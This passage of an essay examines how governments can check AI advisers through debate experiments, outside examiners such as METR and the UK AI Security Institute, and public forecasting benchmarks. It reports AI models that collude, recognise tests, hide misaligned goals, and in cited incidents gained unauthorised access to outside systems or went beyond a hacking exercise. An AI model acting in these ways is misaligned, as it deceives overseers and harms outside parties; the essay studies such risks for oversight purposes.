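The later version of the study adds claims about climate change, and Rahman and colleagues report that debate has an advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The advantage was 10 points on the COVID-19 claims, so the lower figure presumably comes from the climate claims, and debate may help less on some subjects than on others.

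The case for debate is stronger as insurance. Debate may reduce the judge's accuracy somewhat when the adviser is right, but when the adviser is wrong, judging by the COVID-19 figures, it nearly doubles the judge's chance of reaching the truth, from 37% to 70%. A ministry cannot tell beforehand whether its adviser is right. A captured or deceptive adviser might also have an excellent record on ordinary questions and mislead the ministry only on the few in which its maker, or the system itself, has a stake.

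### Experiments with human judges in 2026

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology. They balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued about a more specific statement, taking three turns each of at most 100 words.

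Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. The gain from debate is large, but the judges started below the 50% expected from a coin toss and finished only 7.6 points above it.

When Carro and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). An institution can therefore collect separate votes without holding a discussion. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, so an institution can also use confidence to decide which verdicts need a second look.

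Replacing the human judges with cheaper AI models would save time, but the results were inconsistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that might be due to chance. Identical AI judges on a panel also tended to conform. In panels of three, a judge that was alone in having the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge that was alone in having the wrong answer.

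Human judges respond to style as well as evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. Some debaters used devices such as jargon, padding or faulty logic. These devices shifted verdicts towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right, and few judges could tell which side was using them. Speaking order also affected the verdicts.

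These weaknesses have partial remedies. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time and swapped the order of their arguments. An institution could do the same, and could also hold both sides to the same length and require plain language. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges assess the evidence and the logic before they decide. In their study, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right more often, though they may simply have been more careful readers.

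### When checking an answer makes people surer of it

The judges in these experiments did not know which answer the AI would have given on its own. People judging such arguments in an office often will know, and may be inclined to accept that answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the broader tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

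*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied people who knew that an AI system was right most of the time. In a pilot, 192 people answered two-option questions about law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, with help from GPT-3.5. Those who only chatted with the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also saw an AI-written argument for each option were right 73% of the time. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done at least as well by accepting all its answers.

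In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4 and then checked it online. Half also received guidance from the model on what to look up, but this gave no overall advantage. In both groups, online research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This is likely because people search for the claims in front of them and find pages that repeat those claims.

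Recchia and colleagues did not test debates in which each side answers the other over several turns, so their results do not contradict the gains that Rahman's and Carro's groups found. Their results show that an experiment should compare any method of checking an AI with simply believing it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI model had beaten both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who ended up wrong (an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6). Participants may simply have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy improves the score but provides no oversight, because it catches none of the model's mistakes on questions the person cannot answer.

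A ministry that holds debates should therefore hide from the judge which answer its usual adviser prefers. It should also record the judge's answer before the debate, as these experiments did, so it can later check whether debates move judges toward the correct answer.

### When both debaters miss the same fact

Rahman's and Carro's groups both used two copies of the same model as debaters. Copies share most of their mistakes, and even models from different makers share many. If neither copy has seen the appendix about the bypass, neither will bring it up in the debate.

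On a true-or-false question, one debater always defends the truth, but it may do so badly if it doesn't believe what it is arguing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect for questions of opinion. If it also holds for factual questions, a model that is mistaken will argue more persuasively for the wrong answer than for the right one. This resembles the finding that human devil's advocates are less effective than sincere dissenters.

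When a question has many possible answers, both debaters can be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own answers to coding and reasoning problems. When both were wrong, the AI judges tended to endorse an argument that sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this more likely. Debate did worse than a single adviser in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge the debaters' answers without any arguments worked at least as well as debate or a single adviser.

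*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports better results from a different arrangement, in which one model proposed a solution and another criticised it. This helped weaker AI judges with code and logic in three pairings of models. It failed when the judge merely summarised the criticism, or was already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones. A single opening criticism worked as well as a full debate with rebuttals. If human judges respond in the same way, a ministry could get most of the benefit by having a second model write one critique of each recommendation. In either arrangement, the judge should be free to reject every answer.

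Debaters might also collude. Suppose both are copies of a model that has come to favour its maker's products. If asked whether the ministry should buy a rival's system, both might leave out the strongest argument for buying it, and the judge would hear them debate only other points. Training discourages this by rewarding debaters for winning, since a debater that withholds a strong argument gives up a chance to win. An institution that uses the finished models doesn't give them that reward.

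*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes two additions that would make collusion harder. One is cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has not seen what came later, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. The other is to give each debater tools for inspecting the opponent's internal workings, so it can win by showing the judge evidence of deception. Few ministries could do the second, because it requires access to the model's parameters and reliable tools for interpreting them.

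Choosing advisers from different makers is easier and also reduces shared mistakes. A ministry could then test the pair by planting known errors in some of the first adviser's recommendations and counting how many the second reports. A low count would be a reason to replace the second adviser, even though it would not show whether that adviser was colluding or merely weak.

### Arguments too complex to judge

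Some false arguments are too long for anyone to refute. Suppose an adviser defends a pension reform with a calculation of 200 steps, one of which is wrong. From its own estimate, the opponent suspects that the result is far too optimistic, but neither it nor the judge can find the faulty step. The opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound calculation. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The central hope of debate is that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose, which is not true of an obfuscated argument.

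Carro and colleagues mention a proposed remedy called prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator says how likely each one is to be true. If the estimator gives each of 200 independent claims a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 13%. This gives the judge grounds to distrust the conclusion without the estimator having to find the false claim.

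The remedy works only if the verdict stays the same when these estimates change slightly. In the pension example it does not, because the whole calculation has an 82% chance of being right if each step has a 99.9% chance. Few people or models can reliably tell 99% from 99.9%. An adviser with a good case can often avoid the problem by offering several short, independent arguments for the same conclusion, and a ministry could ask for its advice in that form.

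Arguing honestly can also take too much computation. In the original theory, the number of steps the honest debater needs may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. For a problem of size 50, this could mean 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion, compared with 2,500 if the number of steps grew with the square of the size. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which the honest side can always win in a manageable number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. This is a mathematical result about idealised debaters, and it does not protect a human judge from jargon or padding.

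Debate also works less well as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study that used four games to test methods of supervising a stronger system. Debate was the most successful method, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four conditions that must hold for debate to make an AI research agent safe: the agent has become good at debating, being good at debating implies that it is mostly honest, it does not become much less honest once in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The last condition is also useful to governments deciding when to rely on debate. An occasional error would do little harm in choosing which of 50 schools to repair first, but a lot in deciding whether to launch a military strike.

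### The judge's time and the risk of false balance

If each debate takes 11 minutes, as in the COVID-19 experiment, one person would spend about five working weeks a year judging 1,000 recommendations. A panel of five would spend about half a year of working time combined. A ministry could spare that much staff time, but a minister could not do the judging personally, and debates about a budget or a treaty would take much longer than those about a single claim. A ministry could start with one written critique of each recommendation and hold a full debate only when the critique raises a point that the first adviser cannot answer with a document.

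The other drawback is false balance. A debate gives both sides equal time, which can make a settled question look open. The climate website Skeptical Science reports research in which telling people that experts disagreed reduced their support for environmental policies and vaccination.

After a debate in the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream judges had abandoned about 13% of the answers they originally had right and corrected about 43% of those they had wrong. This improved their overall accuracy because they started out wrong on more than a third of the claims. If the same rates applied to questions that officials already get right 95% of the time, debate would reduce their accuracy to about 84%. At these rates, debate improves accuracy only when it starts below about 76%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the wrong side of a settled question usually has weaker arguments, but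 the risk is a reason not to debate everything.

Debate is most useful for important questions on which officials are unsure and the advisers can point to evidence that a judge can check. For settled questions, a ministry can reduce false balance by letting the second adviser concede. Rahman and colleagues told their single adviser to put winning above absolute honesty, which made sense in an experiment on persuasion, but a public body should not do the same. If the second adviser has looked for a serious objection to a vaccine programme and found none, it should tell the judge so rather than invent the best case it can.

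## Outside examiners of AI companies: METR and the UK AI Security Institute

A debate or written critique tests one recommendation at a time, and only when somebody can check the facts. A ministry mostly asks for advice on questions it cannot answer itself, so it has little chance of noticing an AI adviser that misleads it only when its developer's interests are at stake.

Users also see only the finished answers, not what went wrong in the company's internal tests or what advice other customers received. They can set test questions, but a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better during the test.

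If the company cooperates, an outside examiner can also run a model with its safeguards switched off, search records of the model's past behaviour, interview engineers, and compare the company's internal documents with its public ones. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

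METR also reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risks of its own models.

### Agreement with the conclusions, doubts about the evidence

The first report METR reviewed in 2026 was Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic argued that the model had a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that serve aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, including sabotage of decisions within major governments, which is close to deceptive advice.

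For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with nine of the 15 claims it graded, mostly agreed with five and was uncertain about one, but it found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind eight of the 15. It was uncertain about the claim that matters most for advice, which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests used artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not studied in depth whether the model recognised them as tests.

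The private correspondence led METR to drop or soften some objections. It also revealed that an Anthropic experiment on how well the model could carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed used a flawed method and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research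 in any key field.

The March review also relied partly on Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence that a model cannot do anything dramatic, but much weaker evidence about its advice, since slanting a few important answers would cause no visible incident.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, ran to 186 pages and raised the estimated misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well spot a gap in the argument, but its opinion of its own trustworthiness is not independent.

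METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If they are right, the main reason for reassurance will weaken as the models improve.

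### More access, more redaction

Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its sabotage report. METR read them and thought that publishing them would harm the company without telling the public much about the risk, although it would have released part of one passage. Anthropic's February report on automated research also drew heavily on unpublished tests and monitoring, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did not assess whether the company was right to leave this material out.

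Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review of misalignment risk, though it could have blocked publication. However, Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

METR had much deeper access for a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out, however, that they did not have unrestricted use of the company's systems or unreleased models.

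METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate fell to 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models.

This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Deeper access thus led to a better-informed verdict that outsiders were less able to check. This will often happen, because the evidence most useful for judging a company's progress is also valuable to its competitors.

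Readers of such a verdict have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. An outside review can also reveal differences between what a company writes privately and what it publishes. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, its central estimate was also just below two, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

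METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it did not fully concede METR's point.

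The company revised its documents in response to earlier criticism and sent METR a new version of the sabotage report on 3 March. METR (2026) expected the public version to follow it. METR published reviews of both versions. This is useful because readers with only the second review would not have known what the company had got wrong at first.

Preparing for an outside examination can uncover a problem. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

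### A government's own examiner

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body with more than 100 technical specialists who test the most advanced models. The case for it is that a government needs its own judgement. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament on 12 October that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and control the dangers of their own systems (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

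AISI is not a regulator, and its access depends on agreement with the companies. Narayan described weeks of work with AI developers and the US government to keep AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models. AISI was testing several of these models at the time, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A body with a legal right to inspect models would not have had to negotiate for this access.

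In July, OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The chair of a House of Commons committee, Dame Chi Onwurah, had already written to Narayan on 4 September in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still sufficient or the government was considering new legal requirements.

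A state examiner can pass secret findings to ministers who have the power to act on them, for example by refusing to buy a system. But a government that wants companies' investment, software and early access has reasons to be tactful about their faults. In the statement, Narayan also promised to keep the UK at the forefront of AI innovation and to extend a programme in which AI had helped to find and address 1,352 security vulnerabilities across 18 departments. A state examiner is also a poor defence against capture by the state. If a cabinet chose its adviser's sources to suit its policies, an institute that answered to the same cabinet would find it hard to object.

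A private examiner can criticise both the company and the government, so having a private examiner as well as a government one provides some redundancy. But the two are not completely separate. AISI is one of METR's funders and partners, both work with the same few developers, and a company that stopped cooperating could shut out both at once. In early 2026 METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Using one examiner makes the companies easier to compare, but that examiner may overlook the same danger at all four.

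### What makes an examiner independent

Company auditors have a well-known conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. METR avoids this by relying on donations. It refuses money from AI companies and donations made or directed by employees of the leading ones. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which it relies on for research, engineering and evaluations. Losing this would make its work more expensive, but a company that can withdraw free use of its models has less influence over an examiner than one that pays the examiner's salaries.

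Access gives a company more influence over its evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace for the six METR employees who moved in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

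Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. He is right about authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. But his conclusion goes too far. Although METR cannot stop Anthropic from doing anything, it can embarrass the company. In the two months after Gyges wrote, METR published three documents that contradicted or qualified Anthropic's account of itself. METR would be a stronger check if Anthropic had to give notice and public reasons before ending METR's access, or if the law guaranteed that access.

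METR now has a stronger right to publish. Under the older terms, Anthropic could veto METR's October review. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot block the embedded team's conclusions. It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An examiner needs at least the right to say that something is missing and whether it matters to the verdict, because otherwise readers cannot tell a heavily edited review from a complete one.

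Examiners also depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

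It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the recipient is a safety organisation. But employees elsewhere cannot see the evidence either, and some may decide it is safest to tell an examiner as little as possible. Agreeing written rules in advance about what staff may tell an examiner would protect both the staff and the company. Some publication about OpenAI continued despite the dismissals. On 22 October, METR released the results of a three-week test of the company's internal monitoring, in which its tester and one from another organisation had found new vulnerabilities.

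People who move between companies and public bodies create another conflict. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chairs ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. In 2026 he took what Onwurah called a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the chair. ARIA does not examine AI companies, but its chair could learn commercially valuable information about the research it funds. In her House of Commons letter, Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal from particular decisions. She requested a reply by 18 September. Narayan's statement in October did not mention the matter.

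METR has a milder version of the problem. It has acknowledged, in a passage Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. Equally strict rules for AI would exclude many of the people who understand the systems best, because these experts are few and many have worked at the same companies or know one another. A more practical rule would require examiners to disclose their ties, bar those with close ties from the relevant reviews, and impose a waiting period before examiners take jobs at companies they have examined.

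### Examining the advice itself

METR and AISI mostly test for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking or evading human control. A model could pass every such test and still give poor advice about pensions, so examining advice would need additional tests.

To measure accuracy, an examiner can plant questions whose answers it knows but the adviser cannot look up, such as the result of an unpublished survey. If the adviser answers 300 of these without a mistake, the examiner can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar questions is below 1%. But if the adviser slants one answer in a thousand, 300 questions chosen at random will miss the fault about 74% of the time. The examiner should therefore set many questions on subjects where the maker could gain from a slanted answer. Public forecasts can also test the adviser on questions that nobody can answer yet.

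Consistency is easier to test. The examiner asks the same question in several ways, including as an enthusiast and as a sceptic. If the adviser's estimate of a port's future traffic rises whenever the person asking sounds keen, the estimate is partly flattery. This test cannot replace the first test, because an adviser can be consistently wrong.

Slant toward the maker is harder to measure because many policy questions have no agreed answer. The examiner can still test for it by changing only the names. Suppose it writes 200 pairs of bids for government contracts, puts the maker's name on one bid in each pair and a rival's on the other, and asks the adviser to choose. It then swaps the names and asks again. A fair adviser should choose the same bid both times. Suppose the adviser does so for 160 pairs, but chooses whichever bid has the maker's name in 30 and whichever has the rival's in 10.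 If it had no preference between the names, those 40 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this favourable to the maker would happen by chance only about once in 900 tests.

Swapping names will not expose a bias that all AI companies share, such as one against regulating AI. To detect such a bias, the examiner could compare the adviser's recommendations on AI with those on other industries with comparable risks, and have human specialists judge whether the differences make sense.

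With the ministry's consent, the examiner could mix test questions into the ministry's normal requests to reduce evaluation awareness. It should test the system the ministry actually uses, including its instructions and approved sources, since these can slant the advice of a sound model. Examiners can inspect a downloadable model without the maker's permission, but they still need the ministry's help to test the whole system.

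### Expense, leaks and false reassurance

METR's 11-week study of one question at one company took roughly 27 person-weeks. There are too few specialists now to repeat that for every new model and every ministry's AI adviser. An examiner could automate the planted questions so that its staff could concentrate on unexpected results. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. Repeatable tests would also let a second examiner check the first.

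Every examiner is another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. For the most sensitive work, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they discuss it by codename. Attackers still stole a METR key for access to public models in 2026 and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive either time. A hostile government would have more to gain from a successful attack on an examiner that held several companies' secrets.

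Testing can also harm outsiders. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI itself reported the incident and no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

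False reassurance may do more damage than any of these because it can affect everyone who relies on the review. Suppose one adviser in ten has a serious hidden fault, and a review finds half of these faults and fails no sound adviser. An adviser that passes still has about a 5% chance of a serious fault. If officials stop checking its advice because it passed, they may be worse off than before the review.

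The wording of the verdict makes this mistake more likely. In 2026 METR repeatedly agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low or very low, but it meant the risk of catastrophe. A finance minister who remembers only that METR agreed has not learned whether Claude can forecast tax revenue or compares Anthropic's products fairly with a rival's. Examiners could help prevent this misunderstanding by listing beside each verdict the uses they did not test and the evidence they did not see.

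## Public forecasting records for AI and human advisers

A public forecasting record requires less trust than an examiner's verdict based on evidence people cannot see, because anyone can check the record. The adviser, human or AI, publishes a dated probability before anyone knows the outcome, and somebody later scores it against what happened. After enough forecasts, users can judge the adviser by its results instead of its reputation.

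An adviser's forecasts have to be specific for a public record to work. "Inflation may prove persistent" fits almost any outcome, but if the adviser says "There is a 30% chance that official inflation in December will be above 4%", anyone can check the outcome in January.

The idea owes most to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s how fundamentally eminent analysts disagreed about the Cold War. Tetlock began collecting predictions that he could check, and reported in 2005 that specialists had done barely better than chance. In a 2015 book, he and Dan Gardner described a small group of much better forecasters, whom they called superforecasters.

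### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Rahman and colleagues checked their judges' confidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose an adviser gives a port strike an 80% chance, and it happens. That forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The adviser also gives a 30% chance to high inflation and a 60% chance to the passage of a bill, and neither happens, so those forecasts score 0.09 and 0.36. The adviser's Brier score is the average of the three, 0.163.

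An adviser who wants the lowest average score should report exactly what it believes. If it believes the probability is p but reports q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The adviser cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q = p. If the adviser believes the probability is 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for honestly reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

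Some scoring rules lack this property. If the score were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, an honest forecast of 70% would have an expected score of 0.42 and a false forecast of 100% would have 0.30. Because lower scores are better, advisers would do best by claiming to be certain.

Even the Brier score rewards honest forecasts only when advisers care about their average score. A company that wants to come first among a hundred rivals may do better by exaggerating, because a few lucky extreme forecasts could lift it above more accurate competitors. A government that hires whichever adviser tops a leaderboard encourages this exaggeration.

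### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Scores from different questions are hard to compare. A Brier score of 0.1 would be terrible for forecasting sunrises and superb for forecasting coups.

ForecastBench is a public test that compares AI systems with superforecasters and tries to adjust for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, runs it. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. A program generates half of them, called dataset questions, from published series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One of them asked whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. ForecastBench converts the adjusted Brier scores into an index:

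index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Always answering 50% earns 50 points, and perfect foresight earns 100.

In October 2025 superforecasters were still ahead of the best AI model, GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 (lower is better), according to a review by the forecasting site Metaculus (2026). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

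If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, which is why the institute wrote "likely". Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. These questions more often require judgement about unusual events, while dataset questions favour systems that can look up a lot of data.

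Harford reports that by October the best AI systems scored 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose language models with no special tuning scored just over 61.

### Old human forecasts and copied prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputed the finding within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, pointed out that all the human scores come from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The AI systems have been answering different questions since then, and the statistical adjustment that connects the human and AI scores becomes less reliable over time, as the institute acknowledges. Superforecasters also do better in teams. An earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, said that even the company's most basic projects usually put at least 16 superforecasters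 on each question and let them revise their forecasts as news arrives.

Scores from different dates are not comparable either. Dominus (2026) noted in *The Copier Line* that the superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and had not changed. The index depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had increased.

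A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that comparing one AI model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters is unfair to the model, since a crowd's median usually beats its individual members. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which is itself a small crowd of models.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens amounts to a forecast of about 36%. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices, and it submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions.

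Dominus tested this objection on 423,396 forecasts. Someone who submitted every price as shown would have scored 70.93 in August 2026. Using the newer prices from the day the forecasts were due would have raised that score to 72.26. Cassi's system scored 76.6, so copying alone cannot explain its result. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6.

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the market prices and 51.5 without them, barely better than always forecasting 50%.

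A ministry that pays for advice can look up prediction market prices for free, so a useful record would show how much more accurate an adviser was than the best free forecast. Many of the ministry's own questions have no market, and an adviser that depends on market prices may do badly on them.

The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, and Harford wrote in October that it was gathering more human forecasts. The institute had apparently published no results by early December. Good Judgment expects the new round to repeat the original flaw if it follows the old design, and would prefer an ongoing competition on questions that real decision-makers choose.

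The dispute is about whether AI systems forecast as well as the world's best human forecasters. Few ministries employ superforecasters, so their realistic alternative to AI is their own officials, whose forecasts have usually not been scored. On ForecastBench, the best AI systems do much better than the general public.

### Metaculus and the hidden forecasts

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by having people and AI systems forecast the same questions in the same season. Its spring 2026 FutureEval tournament had 173 automated forecasters, or bots, and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals, chosen by Metaculus for their records on the site, answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions,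 so luck on the shared 99 could not affect which bots it chose.

Metaculus compared the two teams' median forecasts, or their averages when the answer was a number. For an event that happened, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability).

If the bots forecast 60%, the professionals forecast 75%, and the event happened, the score is −22. Zero means the two teams did equally well. The last column of the table shows the bot forecast that would produce each season's average score if the professionals had forecast 80% and the event happened.

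| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The spring score has a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots might have been slightly better or somewhat worse than the professionals. The bots' improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to be due to chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an even smaller gap, but the change since spring could be due to chance. Individual professionals kept an advantage for longer. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer.

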